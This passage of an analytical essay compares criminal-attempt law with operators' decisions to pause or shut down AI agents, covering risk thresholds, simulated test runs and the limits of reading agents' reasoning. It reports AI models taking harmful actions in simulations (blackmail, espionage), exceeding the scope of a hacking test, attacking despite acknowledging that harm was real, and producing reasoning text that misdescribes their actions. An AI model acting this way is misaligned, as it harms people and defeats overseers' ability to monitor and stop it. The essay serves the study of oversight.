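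Small risks also add up, as Ashton notes in discussing recklessness. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of making a wrongful transfer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Pausing them all would still cost $200,000, twice the expected loss of $100,000. But a company that could not survive one such loss would have a reason to pause them.

Some harms are hard to put a dollar figure on, such as a false tip to the police about a murder. In Anthropic's simulations, models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, though the company has since reported progress in reducing this behaviour in its blackmail tests. If the harm were equivalent to $100 million and a pause still cost $200, the threshold for pausing would be 0.0002%. Hardly anyone could estimate a probability that small, so in practice the operator should require approval every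 time an agent reaches such an action.

### Measuring how often an agent would go on

To apply the probable desistance test to an AI agent, an operator can copy the agent's situation at step 4, connect the copies to an imitation bank, run them many times and count how many release the transfer. A court could not rerun Rizzo's search for Charles Rao in this way to see how often he would have committed the robbery.

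The British test gives a real frequency of this general kind, nine runs out of 43, or about 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. That range is clearly above the 0.2% threshold for a pause, but it includes the 20% threshold for a shutdown, so the test can't show whether the true rate exceeds that threshold.

The figure measures how often one model exceeded the scope of a hacking test with its safeguards off, not how likely a payments agent is to steal. It also counts whole runs, but an operator needs to know how likely the agent is to complete the theft from a particular step. Even if no copy released the transfer in testing, the operator would need about 1,500 runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.2%. The results would also be a poor guide if the agent behaved differently with the imitation bank than with a real one.

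### Where the comparison with criminal attempt weakens

Courts usually have to infer what a defendant intended. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, and replies that algorithms can be "peered into". This is true of a program that stores explicit estimates of what its actions will cause, but Ashton notes that some algorithms make no such predictions. The reasoning text an agent produces as it works gives a less direct view than stored estimates would, because it may leave out or misdescribe what determines the agent's actions. It may also include ideas that the agent never acts on.

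Reasoning text can therefore mislead in both directions. While analysing its earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added stronger signs to one transcript that the exercise was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. An operator who read the acknowledgement might have expected the model to stop.

It would be sensible to treat alarming and reassuring text in an agent's reasoning differently. A proposed unauthorised transfer can justify a quick check, even though the agent may drop the idea. If the agent has searched other people's files for credentials, a reassuring explanation should not be enough to cancel the check. A permanent shutdown should require evidence from the action log as well as the reasoning text, much as the Model Penal Code requires conduct that corroborates a confession.

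A mistaken stop also usually does much less harm than a wrongful conviction. A wrongly convicted person may lose years of their life, while an agent can often resume after ten minutes. Many arguments for drawing the line late in criminal law are therefore much weaker here. But a pause that delays wages past a deadline could cost far more than $200, and one that interrupts a half-finished change to a database could itself do damage. The operator should estimate the harm a pause could do in the particular task.

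Deterrence is one reason for punishing attempts, but it hardly matters when deciding when to pause an AI system. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a pause would deter the payments agent. Its developers can still use what they learn from the incident, and Fortune reports that Anthropic is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. The people and companies responsible for agents can be deterred, which is one reason to take Krook's proposals on liability seriously.

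The chance to turn back is partly a matter of fairness for a human defendant, but its value for an agent is mostly practical. Anthropic reports that in some of the earlier incidents the models tried to stop the task themselves. An operator who always interrupts at step 3 will never find out how often this happens and will delay a lot of harmless work. Running copies in a test environment provides the same information without risking real money.

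Finally, an AI system might have interests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes an assessment of model welfare. If AI systems do have interests, a short pause would probably harm them very little, while a permanent shutdown might harm them more, depending on whether the company keeps the model and runs other copies. An operator could count this harm as a cost of intervening. If that raised the cost of a shutdown from $20,000 to $50,000, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. Nobody can reliably put a figure on this harm, but an operator who takes the possibility seriously has another reason to prefer a pause to a shutdown when either would prevent the transfer.
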